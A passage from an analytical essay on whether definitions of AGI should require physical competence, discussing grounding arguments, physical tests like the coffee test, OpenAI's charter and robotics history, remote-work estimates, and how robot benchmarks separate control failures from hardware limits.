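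Tan and Jaiswal give a more everyday example, the question "can I eat this banana, and why?" The answer depends on facts that a sentence about a banana mostly leaves out, such as whose banana it is, whether the meal has started, whether the person has an allergy and whether the banana is made of wax. Even if the question is only about ripeness, they argue, any explanation eventually rests on other people having safely eaten bananas of that colour.

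Spiegel applies the point to language models. Researchers trained a model on sequences of legal moves in the board game Othello and could then work out the state of the board from the model's internal activity. Some people take this as evidence that predicting text produces a model of the world. Spiegel replies that the moves in Othello fully determine the board, so people can play it with pen and paper, but no description fully determines the physical world in which someone sweeps a floor. The Othello model had also learned shortcuts that don't hold in every game, such as treating a square as empty if its name didn't appear before a certain other square's in the list of moves. He suspects that language models know the rules governing words in a similar way and have only a superficial grasp of what the words are about.

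LeCun has tried to estimate how much a body contributes. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and he puts the flow through the optic nerve at about 20 megabytes per second:

16,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 20 million bytes ≈ 1.2 × 10¹⁵ bytes

A large language model of the time trained on about 2 × 10¹³ bytes of text, which would take a person 170,000 years to read but is over 50 times less than the child has seen. The interviewer, Lex Fridman, objected that language is already compressed, so a byte of text may contain far more useful information than a byte of vision. Children blind from birth receive none of those visual bytes, yet they grow up with ordinary intelligence. They still touch and move, so their development is not evidence against grounding in general, but it does show that counting bytes is a poor way to measure it.

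*NeuroAI and Beyond* (Fellous, Cauwenberghs et al., 2026), a report on a workshop of neuroscientists and AI researchers, hypothesises that embodiment is necessary, though perhaps not sufficient, "to create generally intelligent agents". Its main evidence is that the only agents everyone agrees are intelligent have bodies. It also cites an evolutionary continuity between the complex behaviour of humans and that of animals such as octopuses and chimpanzees. But these agents also all breathe and descend from a common ancestor, and no one infers that general intelligence requires breathing. Evolution had no way to make a mind without a body, so we cannot learn from evolved animals whether engineers could.

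The grounding argument is mostly a causal argument that machines need bodies to acquire common sense, and it has little bearing on the definition of general intelligence. If it is entirely correct, any machine that passes a sufficiently demanding cognitive test must already have had a body, so a physical requirement would exclude no machine that passed the test. Harnad suspected that a machine might be unable to pass even Turing's typed test without the abilities that the Total Turing Test demands. If the argument is wrong, a physical requirement would exclude machines for lacking bodily experience that they didn't need. In either case, the definition can rely on the test results.

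Grounding doesn't require physical competence. Fellous and colleagues count a simulated body in a simulated environment as embodiment, and LeCun told Fridman that intelligence needs grounding in some reality, but that the reality "could be simulated". A machine might therefore get the grounding it needs in a simulated kitchen and still be unable to use a real kettle.

The argument from grounding needs a further premise to show that physical competence belongs in the definition of general intelligence. One candidate is that the ability to act is part of understanding, not merely a way to acquire it. The neuroscientist Joe Paton, in a statement that accompanies the workshop report, asks how a language model could ever grasp the meaning of "grasp" if it has never grasped anything. If knowing what the word means partly consists in being able to grasp things, then a machine that can't do so doesn't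 fully understand the word. But people paralysed from birth know what grasping is, so the premise is hard to accept in full.

The other possible reason for requiring physical competence is that written tests cannot show whether a system understands. Spiegel writes that skill with language is a reasonable sign of general intelligence in a person but not in a language model, whose skill could come from entirely different mechanisms. Fellous and colleagues similarly allow that language models may already show "simulated" general intelligence, and suggest that embodiment may be key to moving to the "actual" kind. This argument treats physical competence as evidence of general intelligence, since a physical test might distinguish the two kinds even if no written test can.

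### Coffee, cooking and other physical tests

A language model may have seen an exam question, or one much like it, in its training text, but it cannot have seen a particular stranger's kitchen unless somebody photographed it. Tan and Jaiswal do not discuss memorised answers, but they explain why the real world is a demanding test: it is unpredictable, events continue while the system is thinking, and the same situation never occurs twice. They think most discerning AI researchers would not be fully convinced that a system is an AGI until it had controlled a robot successfully "in live, uncontrolled interactions for an extended period of time".

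In the best-known physical test, proposed by Wozniak, a machine must enter a random kitchen and make a cup of coffee. It has to find the coffee, the water and a mug, and work out how to use the coffee maker, without breaking or spilling anything. Goldfeder and colleagues value the test because it shows how well human intelligence adapts to unfamiliar places. In 2022, Marcus proposed a harder version, in which the machine must work as a competent cook in an arbitrary kitchen, which also involves handling knives and hot pans and having several dishes ready at the same time. But this was one of five tasks in a bet he offered Musk, and a machine had to manage only three. The other four were understanding films, understanding novels, writing long programs and formalising mathematical proofs, so Musk could have won the bet without a machine that could cook.

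Nils Nilsson, an AI researcher who had worked on early mobile robots, proposed the employment test in 2005. He wrote that systems with true human-level intelligence "should be able to perform the tasks for which humans get paid", and suggested measuring progress by the fraction of jobs that machines could do acceptably. The test requires physical competence only because so many jobs do. In Goertzel's robot-student test, a robot enrols at a university, takes classes as human students do and earns a degree. Most of the difficulty is in the studying, and students can earn many degrees remotely.

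In 2023, the neuroscientist Anthony Zador and colleagues, including LeCun, proposed an embodied Turing test that compares an artificial animal with its living counterpart. An artificial beaver might have to build a dam, for example, and an artificial squirrel might have to jump through trees. The researchers intended the test as a goal for research on abilities that humans share with other animals.

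| Test | Physical skill it requires | Language or study it requires | Could a system with no body pass? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee (Wozniak) | Finding, carrying, pouring, working a machine | Very little | No |
| Cook in any kitchen (Marcus) | The same, plus knives, heat and timing | Recipes and orders | No |
| Employment (Nilsson) | From none to roofing, depending on the job | Everything people do for pay | Only for desk jobs |
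| Robot student (Goertzel) | Getting around a campus, laboratory work in some subjects | A full degree | Nearly, by distance learning |
| Total Turing Test (Harnad) | Everything people can do | Everything people can do | No |
| Embodied Turing test (Zador and colleagues) | Everything the chosen animal can do | None | Only with a simulated body |

Most of these tests are too narrow to define AGI. A robot could make coffee in any kitchen and do nothing else, and a perfect artificial beaver would be impressive without being generally intelligent. Only the Total Turing Test and the full employment test are broad enough, and both are so broad that nobody could finish administering them. The narrower tests are more useful as evidence about one part of a wider claim.

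Physical tasks are weaker evidence of general intelligence than they seem, because a system may be able to memorise how to do them. A system can't memorise the answer to a new problem, and written problems can be new too. If a system proves a theorem that no one had proved before, it can't have found the proof in its training data. But kitchens are rather alike, so a robot that has practised in a thousand of them may make coffee in the next one with a fixed set of movements.

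*Physical AI* contains several warnings of this kind. Chores with different names may require nearly identical movements, while a slightly more slippery surface can force a robot to move differently. A long list of completed chores may therefore show less breadth than it seems to. A task may also be new to the examiner but familiar to the robot. *Physical AI* gives the example of a drawer that won't open because it is latched or jammed, or because the robot has a poor grip. The robot can't tell which from the lack of movement alone, and has to try something to find out. A drawer like that would test intelligence better than another ordinary kitchen. When judging the result, the examiner should also account for any human demonstrations and manual adjustments the robot needed.

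Passing a physical test tells us more about a system's intelligence than failing one. If one system manages months of varied work in strangers' houses, that is strong evidence of broad intelligence, and Tan and Jaiswal are right that it would persuade many people. But a failure may come from weak reasoning, bad motor control or a slippery gripper. A physical trial is therefore more useful as one way of demonstrating AGI than as a condition that every AGI has to meet.

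Tan and Jaiswal also rely on a claim about what convinces people, which can change. In 2023 they wrote that few people were claiming AGI had been achieved. Three years later, Chen and colleagues claimed that AI had human-level intelligence. Chen and colleagues may be in the minority, but their example shows that some experts can be convinced of this without seeing a robot.

### "Physical AGI" as a separate goal

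Some researchers who care most about robots have given their goal its own name. The Shanghai team calls it physical artificial general intelligence, or "physical AGI". They define it as an artificial system that combines broad understanding, learning and reasoning with reliable action in the physical world, and that can solve unfamiliar real-world problems in many domains about as well as capable humans.

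They describe such a system along four dimensions. Breadth is the range of physical conditions in which it can act effectively, and depth is how well and how reliably it performs within that range. Plasticity is its ability to learn a skill when its existing ones fall short, and continuity is whether it retains what it has learned. A robot might show plasticity by learning to handle a new kind of jar after a dozen attempts, but poor continuity if it needs another dozen the next day. These dimensions would apply equally well to a system that only read and wrote. The definition is physical because it requires the system to connect its knowledge to what its own body can do, and to revise that knowledge when its actions have unexpected results.

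A roboticist who speaks of "physical AGI" seems to concede that "AGI" alone can mean a system that only does desk work. If the term already included physical competence, "physical" would be redundant, and nobody would have needed to add it.

But qualifiers don't always work like that. People began to say "acoustic guitar" only after electric guitars had become common, and they did not mean that the older instrument was a special case or that the electric one had a better claim to the name. The Shanghai team also started from "physical AI", the subject of their monograph, rather than from "AGI". They say that physical AGI differs from physical AI in generality, "the 'G' in AGI". They are contrasting a general robot with a narrow one, and do not say whether a system without a body could be an AGI.

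People who add the qualifier therefore concede that "AGI" alone no longer makes people think of robots, but not that the narrower meaning is better. Spiegel could accept the new term and still complain that the old one promises too much. Physical AGI requires broad understanding and reasoning as well as skilled action, so it is more than a physical supplement to cognitive AGI. Neither a paralysed system with full marks from Hendrycks and colleagues nor the perfect artificial beaver would qualify.

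## Defining AGI by paid work, and reporting physical skill separately

Cognitive and physical definitions are both meant to describe a general mind. Another approach is to define AGI by how much of people's work a system could take over. This doesn't settle the dispute by itself, because someone still has to decide which work to count, even though economists can estimate how many jobs need a body.

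### "Most economically valuable work"

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Morris and colleagues like that economic value could be measured, but they object that some abilities associated with intelligence, such as emotional intelligence, have no clear price, and that the definition seems to require deployment.

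The charter does not specify whether "most" means most of all paid work or most desk work, so it is unclear whether it requires physical competence. Only the first reading would require a system to compete with roofers, nurses and cooks as well as lawyers.

Morris and colleagues grant in a footnote that "economically valuable work" might imply robotics. But OpenAI shut down its robotics research in 2021, and they infer from this that the company did not intend that reading.

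OpenAI's decision to disband its robotics team is weak evidence that AGI need not include physical skill. The company made the decision in October 2020, according to its statement in VentureBeat's *OpenAI disbands its robotics research team*, and the news came out the following summer. Shao (2026), in *OpenAI disbands its robotics team*, reports that co-founder Wojciech Zaremba blamed a shortage of robot data and thought there were more efficient routes to AGI. His reasons suggest that robots were a slow way to reach AGI, but they don't settle what an AGI must be able to do. OpenAI was also working on robots when it wrote its charter, which points the other way. 宋 (2026), in the Huxiu article *OpenAI撤销机器人团队*, describes a 2016 research plan that included a robot for basic housework, and a robotic hand that OpenAI had taught to turn a block in its fingers by 2018.

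OpenAI has since returned to robotics. It announced a partnership with the robot maker Figure in 2024 and built its own new team. The partnership ended in February 2025. One of the team's job advertisements, *Control Systems Software Engineer, Robotics*, describes the team's aim as "pushing towards AGI-level intelligence in dynamic, real-world settings". According to The Decoder's *OpenAI starts with infrastructure robots*, chief executive Sam Altman wants robots to help skilled workers build infrastructure in the near term and eventually wants everyone to have a personal robot. He hopes to demonstrate a humanoid in 2027.

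In November 2026 OpenAI broke up its stand-alone robotics team again. The company told Shao that robotics remained a core part of its long-term vision, and that it had moved the researchers to its main research team because its general-purpose models had turned out to be directly applicable to robots. Guanya Shi, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon, took the move to mean that OpenAI sees robotics as "no longer a special problem". A company can close a robotics team because it has given up on robots or because it expects its main models to run them, so, contrary to the footnote's reasoning, the closure is poor evidence that OpenAI excludes robotics from its definition of AGI.

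OpenAI's other statements don't settle the matter. *Our vision for the future of AGI* defines AGI as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans", a definition that doesn't mention work. *Our principles* (Altman, 2026) repeats the mission of ensuring that AGI benefits everyone but doesn't define the term.

### The remote-worker standard

Other people have been clearer about which work they mean. Two essays from 2024 did much to spread the remote-worker standard, which covers only work people can do on a computer. Neither essay offers it as a theory of intelligence.

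In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, describes "powerful AI", a term he prefers to AGI. Such a system is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields and can use every interface available to a person working virtually, including text, audio, video, a mouse and keyboard, and internet access. It can work alone on tasks that would take a person days or weeks. It has no body, but it can operate existing tools, robots and laboratory equipment through a computer. In *Situational Awareness*, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner describes a "drop-in remote worker", an AI agent that a company could take on much like a new employee. It would join the company's chat channels, use the same software as its colleagues and work independently for weeks to finish a project.

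The standard is practical, because a company can give the system a remote job and see whether it does the work. It also seems to exclude motor control, though teleoperation could turn some physical tasks into remote jobs. Dir.bg's *OpenAI тихо влезе в роботиката* describes an OpenAI laboratory in San Francisco where people working in three shifts steer robot arms with hand-held controllers. They put bread in toasters and fold clothes, and the company records the movements as training data. These operators are in the same building as the arms, but with a good enough connection some of them could presumably do this work from another city.

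Read literally, the standard would require an AI to fold the clothes too. Amodei's definition has the same ambiguity. "Operating a robot" could mean telling it to fetch a box or controlling its fingers as they grip the box. People who use the standard mostly have office work in mind, and they could say so by excluding jobs that involve guiding a machine's movements. Otherwise the standard will require more physical skill as teleoperation improves, even if its wording stays the same.

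### Transformative AI

Some definitions don't list skills or jobs. In 2016 Holden Karnofsky of the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy defined transformative AI as AI that brings about a transition comparable to, or more significant than, the agricultural or industrial revolution. A system with no body could meet this definition, and so could a collection of narrow systems, even if none of them were generally intelligent. A highly capable robot would not qualify if it had little effect on the world.

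This definition suits people who care about AI mainly for its consequences. It turns the argument about bodies into the empirical question of whether AI could have such effects without robots. But nobody can test whether a new model is transformative the way they can test it on office work, because the effects depend on how many copies run, what they cost, and what laws and customers allow. It may also take years to recognise a transition on that scale, and a definition that can be applied only in hindsight is little use for deciding what precautions to take.

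### How much work people can do from home

The remote-worker standard matters for the charter because it covers a large part of paid work but perhaps not most of it. In the best-known estimate, from early in the COVID-19 pandemic, *How Many Jobs Can be Done at Home?* (Dingel and Neiman, 2020) found that people could do 37% of US jobs entirely from home. These jobs pay more than average and account for 46% of wages, assuming people in every occupation work the same hours.

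Dingel and Neiman used O*NET, a US database built from surveys about what each occupation involves. They wrote 15 conditions and classed an occupation as impossible to do from home if it met any one of them. Most of the conditions concern the body or its surroundings. For example, they rule out an occupation if handling and moving objects is very important, if most workers are outdoors every day, or if the average worker spends most of the time walking or running. Others have less to do with the body, such as those that rule out an occupation if working directly with the public is very important or if workers use email less than once a month.

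The survey rules oddly class couriers, photographers and childcare workers as able to work from home, but not travel agents and tax examiners. As a check, each author also judged every occupation by hand, and their average came to 32% of jobs and 42% of wages. The rules also class 98% of the country's 8.8 million teachers as able to work from home, which was reasonable in April 2020, when many schools were teaching remotely. Counting those teachers as unable to work from home would lower the 37% by about six points.

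Dingel and Neiman call their figure an upper bound because they ignored many things that make working from home difficult but not impossible. It is not quite an upper bound on the work an AI without a body could do. They counted only jobs that a person could do entirely at home. A nurse's job therefore counts as zero, even if the nurse spends two hours a day writing notes that an AI could write. An AI could also deal with the public by chat or telephone. But the figure may also include some work that such an AI could not do, because a person at home still has hands. Someone who teaches piano by video call, for example, may play a real piano.

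### A system that does all remote work and nothing else

Suppose a system outperforms people at every job they could do entirely from home, but can do no other work. The table gives Dingel and Neiman's estimates of how much paid work those jobs account for.

| Place and method | Share of jobs | Share of wages |
|---|---|---|
| United States, survey rules | 37% | 46% |
| United States, judged by hand | 32% | 42% |
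| San Jose, California | 51% | 66% |
| Austin, Texas | 46% | 58% |
| Cape Coral–Fort Myers, Florida | 28% | 34% |

If "most" means more than half, the system does not do most work in the United States, whether work is measured by jobs or by wages. It does most work in San Jose by both measures, and in Austin by wages but not by jobs. OpenAI's mission concerns all of humanity, and the system would probably do a smaller share of work worldwide, because poorer countries have fewer jobs of this kind. Such jobs make up less than 25% of the total in Mexico and Turkey, though Dingel and Neiman warn that they applied American descriptions of each occupation to other countries.

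If "most" refers only to remote work, a system would need to outperform people at just over half of that work, which is about 19% of US jobs or 23% of wages. This threshold is much lower than the one set by the other reading of the charter, so the system in the example easily meets it but still fails the higher one.

Wages are also an unstable measure of value. If AI made legal drafting nearly free, wages for it would probably fall, and so would its share of economically valuable work. A system could push the share of work it can do below half by doing that work cheaply. Using wages from a year before AI was widespread would avoid this.

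Counting tasks instead of jobs helps the system, because it gets credit for the nurse's notes. Let *h* be the average share of working hours that people in the other 63% of jobs spend on tasks they could do remotely. If everyone works the same hours, the remote share of all working time is:

37% + 63% × *h*

The total passes 50% when *h* is above about 21%, or roughly one day a week. Weighted by wages, the total is 46% + 54% × *h*, which passes 50% when *h* is above about 7%.

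Whether *h* is that high is uncertain. Dingel and Neiman cite a review by Alexandre Mas and Amanda Pallais in which the median worker reported that they could do only 6% of their job from home. If half of all workers can do no more than 6% remotely, the total cannot exceed 53% of working time, even if everyone else could do everything remotely. The real total would presumably be lower. In a survey from the first week of April 2020, respondents did more than 60% of their working hours at home, which suggests a higher total. But online surveys may over-represent people who can work from home, and many people were doing only the parts of their jobs that they could do there.

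On these figures, the answer for "most jobs" in the United States is fairly clearly no. For "most wages" it is no by a narrower margin, and for "most tasks" it is too close to call. Tasks also have no natural unit. "Caring for patients" could be counted as one task or fifty, so unless tasks are weighted by time or pay, rewriting the list can change the result.

### Two levels instead of one verdict

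Another option is to report a cognitive level and a physical level separately instead of giving a single verdict. Morris and colleagues already prefer a series of levels to a single threshold, and they compare theirs to the standard levels of driving automation. Their scale could have a second column for physical tasks. The system in the example might then be rated "Expert" on cognitive tasks, meaning at least as good as 90% of skilled adults, and have no physical level. DeepMind's later work on cognitive profiles also reports abilities separately, though it doesn't give physical skill its own level.

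With two levels, Spiegel and Hendrycks could agree on what a system can do even if they disagreed on what to call it. An employer who wants software could check only the first level, while one who wants a warehouse robot would need to check both.

The existing scale would need changes to suit physical tasks. Its first AI level, "Emerging", begins at the ability of an unskilled human. An unskilled adult can do little programming but can clear a table, carry a sleeping child upstairs and find a key at the bottom of a bag. As Moravec's paradox would suggest, much of the progress in robotics would therefore fall below the first level and go unrecorded. A report of the physical level would also have to name the robot used in the test.

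Reporting two separate levels can still leave out whether a system can combine the abilities. A nurse changing a dressing may notice that the patient is confused, stop, and call a doctor. A system might fail to do this even if it passed a written test of medical judgement and a physical test with bandages. Some physical tests would therefore have to include reasoning about something other than the movement.

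The main drawback is that some institutions need one answer. A forecaster needs a definite event to put a date on, and surveys that ask about "AGI" usually define it for that reason. A law must either apply to a system or not, and contracts have the same problem. Under the deal that Microsoft (2025) announced with OpenAI, the two companies would share revenue until a panel of experts verified that AGI had arrived. If the panel had reported "Expert on cognitive tasks, no physical level", the companies would not have known whether to stop the payments.

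Microsoft and OpenAI took a different approach in April 2026, agreeing that the payments would continue through 2030, up to a total cap, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". The software developer Simon Willison (2026) takes this to mean that the AGI clause is dead. A fixed date works for payments but is less useful for a law meant to take effect when machines reach a certain ability.

Such a law could name a level on one of the two scales, or on both. A rule about automated hacking might use the cognitive level, and a rule about robots caring for patients might use both. Its drafters would have to decide at the start whether robots matter for their purpose, whereas they can put off that decision if they write "AGI".

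## Telling poor motor control from poor robot hardware

A robot's failure may come from its actuators, as Hendrycks and colleagues worried, or from the software that controls them. Researchers can have a person teleoperate the same robot to estimate, at least roughly, how much each contributes.

### The control gap and the hardware gap

Suppose researchers measure three success rates on the same task:

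- S(auto), for the robot working on its own
- S(tele), for a skilled person teleoperating the same robot
- S(hand), for a person using their own hands

The control gap is the autonomous robot's shortfall against the operator. The hardware gap is the operator's shortfall against bare hands.

control gap = 1 − S(auto) / S(tele)

hardware gap = 1 − S(tele) / S(hand)

If the rates are 40%, 80% and 100%, the control gap is 1 − 40/80 = 50% and the hardware gap is 1 − 80/100 = 20%. The gaps don't add up to the total shortfall of 60% because the control gap is a share of the 80% that the hardware allows. Perfect software would raise this robot's success rate from 40% to 80%. Perfect hardware would raise it only to 50%, if the software still succeeded half as often as an operator.

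*Teleopit* (2026) reports the success rates needed to calculate a control gap on one easy task. An operator made a humanoid robot pick up a bottle and put it in a box beside it, and succeeded in 96 of 100 attempts. Two models trained on the successful recordings then succeeded on their own in 18 and 19 of 20 attempts, which gives control gaps of about 6% and 1%. With only 20 attempts, though, 18 successes are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 68% to 99%, so the first gap could be nearly 30% or zero.

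### Where the method breaks

The method assumes that the operator controls the robot perfectly, but operators see the camera picture late and feel little or nothing of what the gripper touches. Both handicaps lower S(tele), which makes the hardware look worse than it is and the software look better.

A teleoperation score also depends on how the interface converts the operator's movements into the robot's. Teleoperated robot hands usually copy the posture of the operator's hand directly. In *TypeTele* (2025), operators using this method handed over an object in 80% of trials but never managed to cut a paper strip with scissors, use a spray bottle or open a large box. The researchers responded by designing a new interface that guides the hand through types of grip, rather than a new hand. A score of zero also leaves the control gap undefined, because the formula divides by that score.

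Success rates ignore speed, so a robot that takes ten minutes to shelve a mug scores the same as one that takes ten seconds. *PhAIL* (Sergey Arkhangelskiy, 2026), a test conducted by the company Positronic Robotics, measured time instead. A robot arm with a two-jaw gripper moved wooden spoons, towels, scissors and batteries from one bin to another, and people teleoperated the same arm for 396 runs as a reference. The best of four models took about seven times as long per item as the people did, a control gap of about 86% in speed. These figures count irrecoverable failures, such as an item lost outside the bins, as very long times.

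Even in a timed comparison, the ranking of models can depend on the statistic used. Arkhangelskiy found that a model called ACT ranked third by average time but first by probability of beating the human on a given item, because it was sometimes quick and often very slow or unsuccessful.

Success rates can also understate the effect of hardware. *TouchBridge* (2026) compared two ways of recording demonstrations for a robot. Teleoperating the robot took 81.7 seconds per demonstration, and people using their own hands with a recording device were seven times faster. If both groups nearly always finished, their success rates would be almost the same despite the difference in speed.

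A robot can also score higher than its operator, because a model that first copies people can improve beyond what it learned from them by practising on its own. *A VLA That Learns From Experience* (2025), from the company Physical Intelligence, describes a T-shirt-folding robot that had two rounds of practice without human corrections. After copying people, it already succeeded nearly every time on the easier laundry, but practice still raised the number of items it folded per hour. If a robot like this reached 90% where its operator reached 80%, the control gap would be −12.5%, meaning that the hardware could do more than the operator was able to show.

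### Butter-Bench: people and language models with the same controls

Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues (2025), in *Butter-Bench*, had people and language models direct the same robot. The researchers work at Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents. The robot was a small wheeled base with a camera and a laser scanner, and no arms. It had to deliver butter around an office, and the test split this errand into five parts and then repeated it as a whole:

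- find the packages by the door
- work out which one holds the butter
- notice that the recipient has moved, and ask where they are
- wait until the recipient confirms taking the butter
- plan a long route in stages of at most four metres

Each model tried each of the six tasks five times. Three people did the same tasks through a web page that offered the same commands, without knowing the tasks or the layout beforehand. The people averaged 95%. Gemini 2.5 Pro came first among the models with 40%, followed by Claude Opus 4.1 with 37% and GPT-5 with 30%.

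The formula gives a control gap of 58% for the best model, but hardly any of it concerns motor control. The model issued commands such as "drive forward 0.2 metres" or "go to this point on the map", and the robot's own software steered and avoided obstacles. Sharrock and colleagues chose such a simple robot on purpose. Companies such as Figure and Google DeepMind use one model in their robots to plan and interact with people, and a second to produce the movements. The first is a language model, and Butter-Bench tests only that part of the system.

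Most of the failures were in planning or social sense. No model noticed that the recipient had moved. Grok 4 announced a delivery and drove off six seconds later, before anyone could have taken the butter. When the models had to plan in stages, they kept picking points in a straight line towards the target, even when walls were in the way. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 60% on that task, but the researchers attributed this to luck, because its failed attempts let the robot drift around the corner. A version of Gemini that Google had trained further for reasoning about the physical world scored 27%, worse than the ordinary Gemini.

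Movement caused some problems. Claude overshot a turn while inspecting the packages, turned back too far, reported that it was lost and gave up. In other tests, a model trying to warn people about some stairs drove closer to photograph them and went over the edge.

People succeeded with the robot nearly every time, so poor hardware can't explain the models' scores. Even the strictest version of the cognitive view has to count these failures as shortfalls of intelligence. Current models may not have the same shortfalls, since all six models tested date from 2025 and language models have improved a great deal since then. Sharrock and colleagues also think that planning wasn't what limited robots at the time. Figure's robots planned with a fairly small language model of 7 billion parameters, and tasks like unloading a dishwasher depended mainly on the part of the system that moves the arms.

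### How a vision-language-action model moves a robot

That part is usually a vision-language-action model, a neural network that takes camera images and an instruction and outputs robot movements. It works in a loop:

1. The model receives the latest camera images, often from one camera on the robot's head and one on each wrist. It also receives the current positions of the joints and an instruction such as "stack the bowls".
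2. It converts small patches of the images and pieces of the instruction into lists of numbers. A network that has already learned from pictures and text relates them to each other, so that "bowls" is connected with the patches that show bowls.
3. It produces a short sequence of movements, with a target for each joint and for the gripper at each moment. Some models pick these from a fixed set of codes, much as a language model picks words. Others start from random numbers and refine them over several passes into a smooth path.
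4. The controllers in the arm turn the targets into motor commands. The robot carries out some or all of the sequence, takes new pictures and starts again.

Developers usually begin with a model that has learned from images and text, train it on recordings from many robots, and then fine-tune it on the task they want. To fine-tune it, a person teleoperates the robot through the task many times. At each moment of a recording, the model receives the camera images and predicts the next movements, and training adjusts its parameters to bring the prediction closer to what the operator did. Benjie Holson, a roboticist interviewed in Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots, and they beat it*, used to doubt that language models would help robots much. He now points out that the model can recognize a teapot before anyone shows it how to lift one.

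A model trained by copying demonstrations performs poorly in situations they did not cover. If the gripper ends up two centimetres to the left of where any operator had it, the model has no example to copy, and its next movement may make the error worse. Many models also act only on the current images, so they have no record of anything that has gone out of view. In March 2026, Physical Intelligence announced a model with short-term and long-term memory for tasks that take more than ten minutes.

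These models are small. Two of the best known, π0.5 from Physical Intelligence and GR00T N1.6 from Nvidia, have about 3 billion parameters each, far fewer than GPT-4 reportedly had.

### The household Olympics

In September 2025, Holson published a set of fifteen household challenges for humanoid robots, with bronze, silver and gold tasks in five events. They included opening a door and walking through it, turning a sock inside out, using a key and washing a greasy pan. He demonstrated the tasks himself. He told Scientific American that he had expected it to be a year or a year and a half before robots could do the hardest ones.

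Physical Intelligence's *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (December 2025) describes how the company fine-tuned its latest model on each task separately, using less than nine hours of data for most of them. The company claimed gold in three of the five events and silver in the other two. By Scientific American's count, it completed 11 of the 15 challenges. The robots had an average success rate of 52% and completed an average of 72% of the steps.

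The company did not publish its operators' success rate, so nobody can calculate the control gap exactly. The gap was 48% if the operators always succeeded and 35% if they succeeded 80% of the time. But the training data came from people teleoperating the robots through these tasks, so the hardware was capable of them.

Physical Intelligence also compared models on the same robots and tasks. A standard vision-language model fine-tuned for the tasks, but without the earlier training on robots, completed 9% of the steps and none of the tasks. Because only the model changed, the difference between its 0% success rate and the other model's 52% came entirely from software.

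The robot failed two of the gold tasks because of its hardware. One was to turn a dress shirt the right way out and hang it up, but the gripper was too wide to fit inside the sleeve, which better software could not have fixed. The other was to peel an orange, which the gripper could not do without a tool. When the company gave the robot a metal tool, it peeled the orange, but the company didn't count this because it broke the rules.

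The results come from the company that made the model, and the company's staff trained the model for each task. Holson was impressed but warned that a different table, different lighting or a different sock might make the robot fail.

### Tests by outsiders

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran a larger comparison, *RoboDojo*, in which companies had no part in the official evaluation. (Both Chens are roboticists, and neither is the philosopher who co-wrote the *Nature* commentary.) The team set 18 tasks for three types of two-armed robot, including stacking bowls, putting the cap on a pen and plugging in a charger. They recorded 100 teleoperated demonstrations of each task and trained ten models on them. Each model attempted each task ten times, from starting positions that the testers restored using a saved image. Three evaluators scored each video without knowing which model they were watching.

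The best model, π0.5, succeeded in 12.8% of attempts, while expert operators controlling the same robots succeeded in all of them. That is a control gap of 87 percentage points. There is no hardware gap by success rate, because nobody could do better than 100% by hand. π0.5 stacked bowls in six attempts out of ten and stood bottles upright in five, but it never plugged in the charger or capped the pen.

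The absence of a hardware gap partly reflects how people choose benchmark tasks. A benchmark needs demonstrations, so its designers leave out tasks the robot's hardware cannot do, which would have excluded the dress shirt. RoboDojo is therefore a good measure of the control gap on tasks the hardware can do, but it provides little evidence of how many household tasks that includes.

The size of the control gap also depends heavily on the task. In *Teleopit*, GR00T N1.7 put the bottle in the box 19 times out of 20, a gap of 1%. On the real robots in RoboDojo, it succeeded in 1.7% of attempts, a gap of 98%. Both teams had trained it on about 100 demonstrations per task. A model's control gap should therefore be reported together with the task.

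*ArmnetBench v0.1* (2026) tested models on cheap robot arms and found much higher success rates. π0.5 came first again, with 47.6%, and the best models reached 60% to 86% on particular tasks. No model managed to put a cable into its clip, a task that involves continuous contact and pressure.

Evidence from unfamiliar homes is weaker, and homes matter most for the coffee test. Physical Intelligence presented π0.5 in April 2025 as a model with "open-world generalization", but the outside testers mentioned above used workbenches and trained the model on the task beforehand. Epoch AI, a research institute that reviewed robotics in 2026, considers transfer to new settings the main bottleneck. It advises against assuming that a robot can do a task in a new place unless somebody has demonstrated it there. It also reports that robots are typically three to ten times slower than people, though speed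 matters less if a robot can tidy a house while everyone is out.

### Rodney Brooks on touch

In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (September 2025), the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued that today's humanoid robots will not learn to use their hands well, because dexterity depends on touch and the robots have almost no sense of touch. Brooks has built robots for decades, and his companies made the Roomba vacuum cleaner. He also has a commercial stake in the question, since his current company sells wheeled warehouse robots and investors have asked him why he bothers when humanoids are about to take over.

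The hairless skin of a human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors, with about 1,000 at the tip of each finger. Some respond to steady pressure and others to the faint vibrations of an object starting to slip. Brooks describes two videos from Roland Johansson's laboratory in Sweden. In the first, a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. In the second, her fingertips are numb from an anaesthetic. She fumbles in the box, fails to pick up a match that has fallen on the table, and takes about four times as long.

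The anaesthetic removed one sensor and left her brain and muscles unaffected, so the videos are a small test of hardware. They also show why success rates are not enough, because she still lit the match, but at about a quarter of her earlier speed. The videos cover only one person and one task, and she could still feel forces through the rest of her hand.

Machines learned to transcribe speech, label pictures and write text from huge collections of data, but Brooks also argues that in each case people had already worked out how to prepare the data. Telephone engineers, for example, had learned which parts of a sound a listener needs to understand the words. There is no comparable technology for recording touch, storing it and playing it back. Companies such as Figure and Tesla have been training robots on videos of people's hands, which show how the fingers move but not how hard they press.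 Brooks also suspects that today's models learn the wrong thing, because they map current sensor readings to the next movement, whereas a person seems to follow a plan and use touch to adjust it.

The best reply comes from Holson, who works with Brooks and whose complaints about robots' missing sense of touch Brooks quotes with approval. Holson had thought that using a key and spreading peanut butter would require force sensing, but he then learned that Physical Intelligence's robots did both with cameras and no force sensors. A wrist camera can show the rubber on the fingers deforming and the bread giving way under the knife, and the model can infer the force from that. "It works way better than I expected", he told Scientific American, though he still considers it an open question whether cameras are enough.

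RoboDojo supports Holson on a narrower point. Its robots recorded camera images and joint positions but no touch readings, yet the operators capped the pen and plugged in the charger every time. The operators may have felt something through the controls, but the gripper did not need a skin of touch sensors for those tasks. Lighting a match or finding a key in a pocket may well require one.

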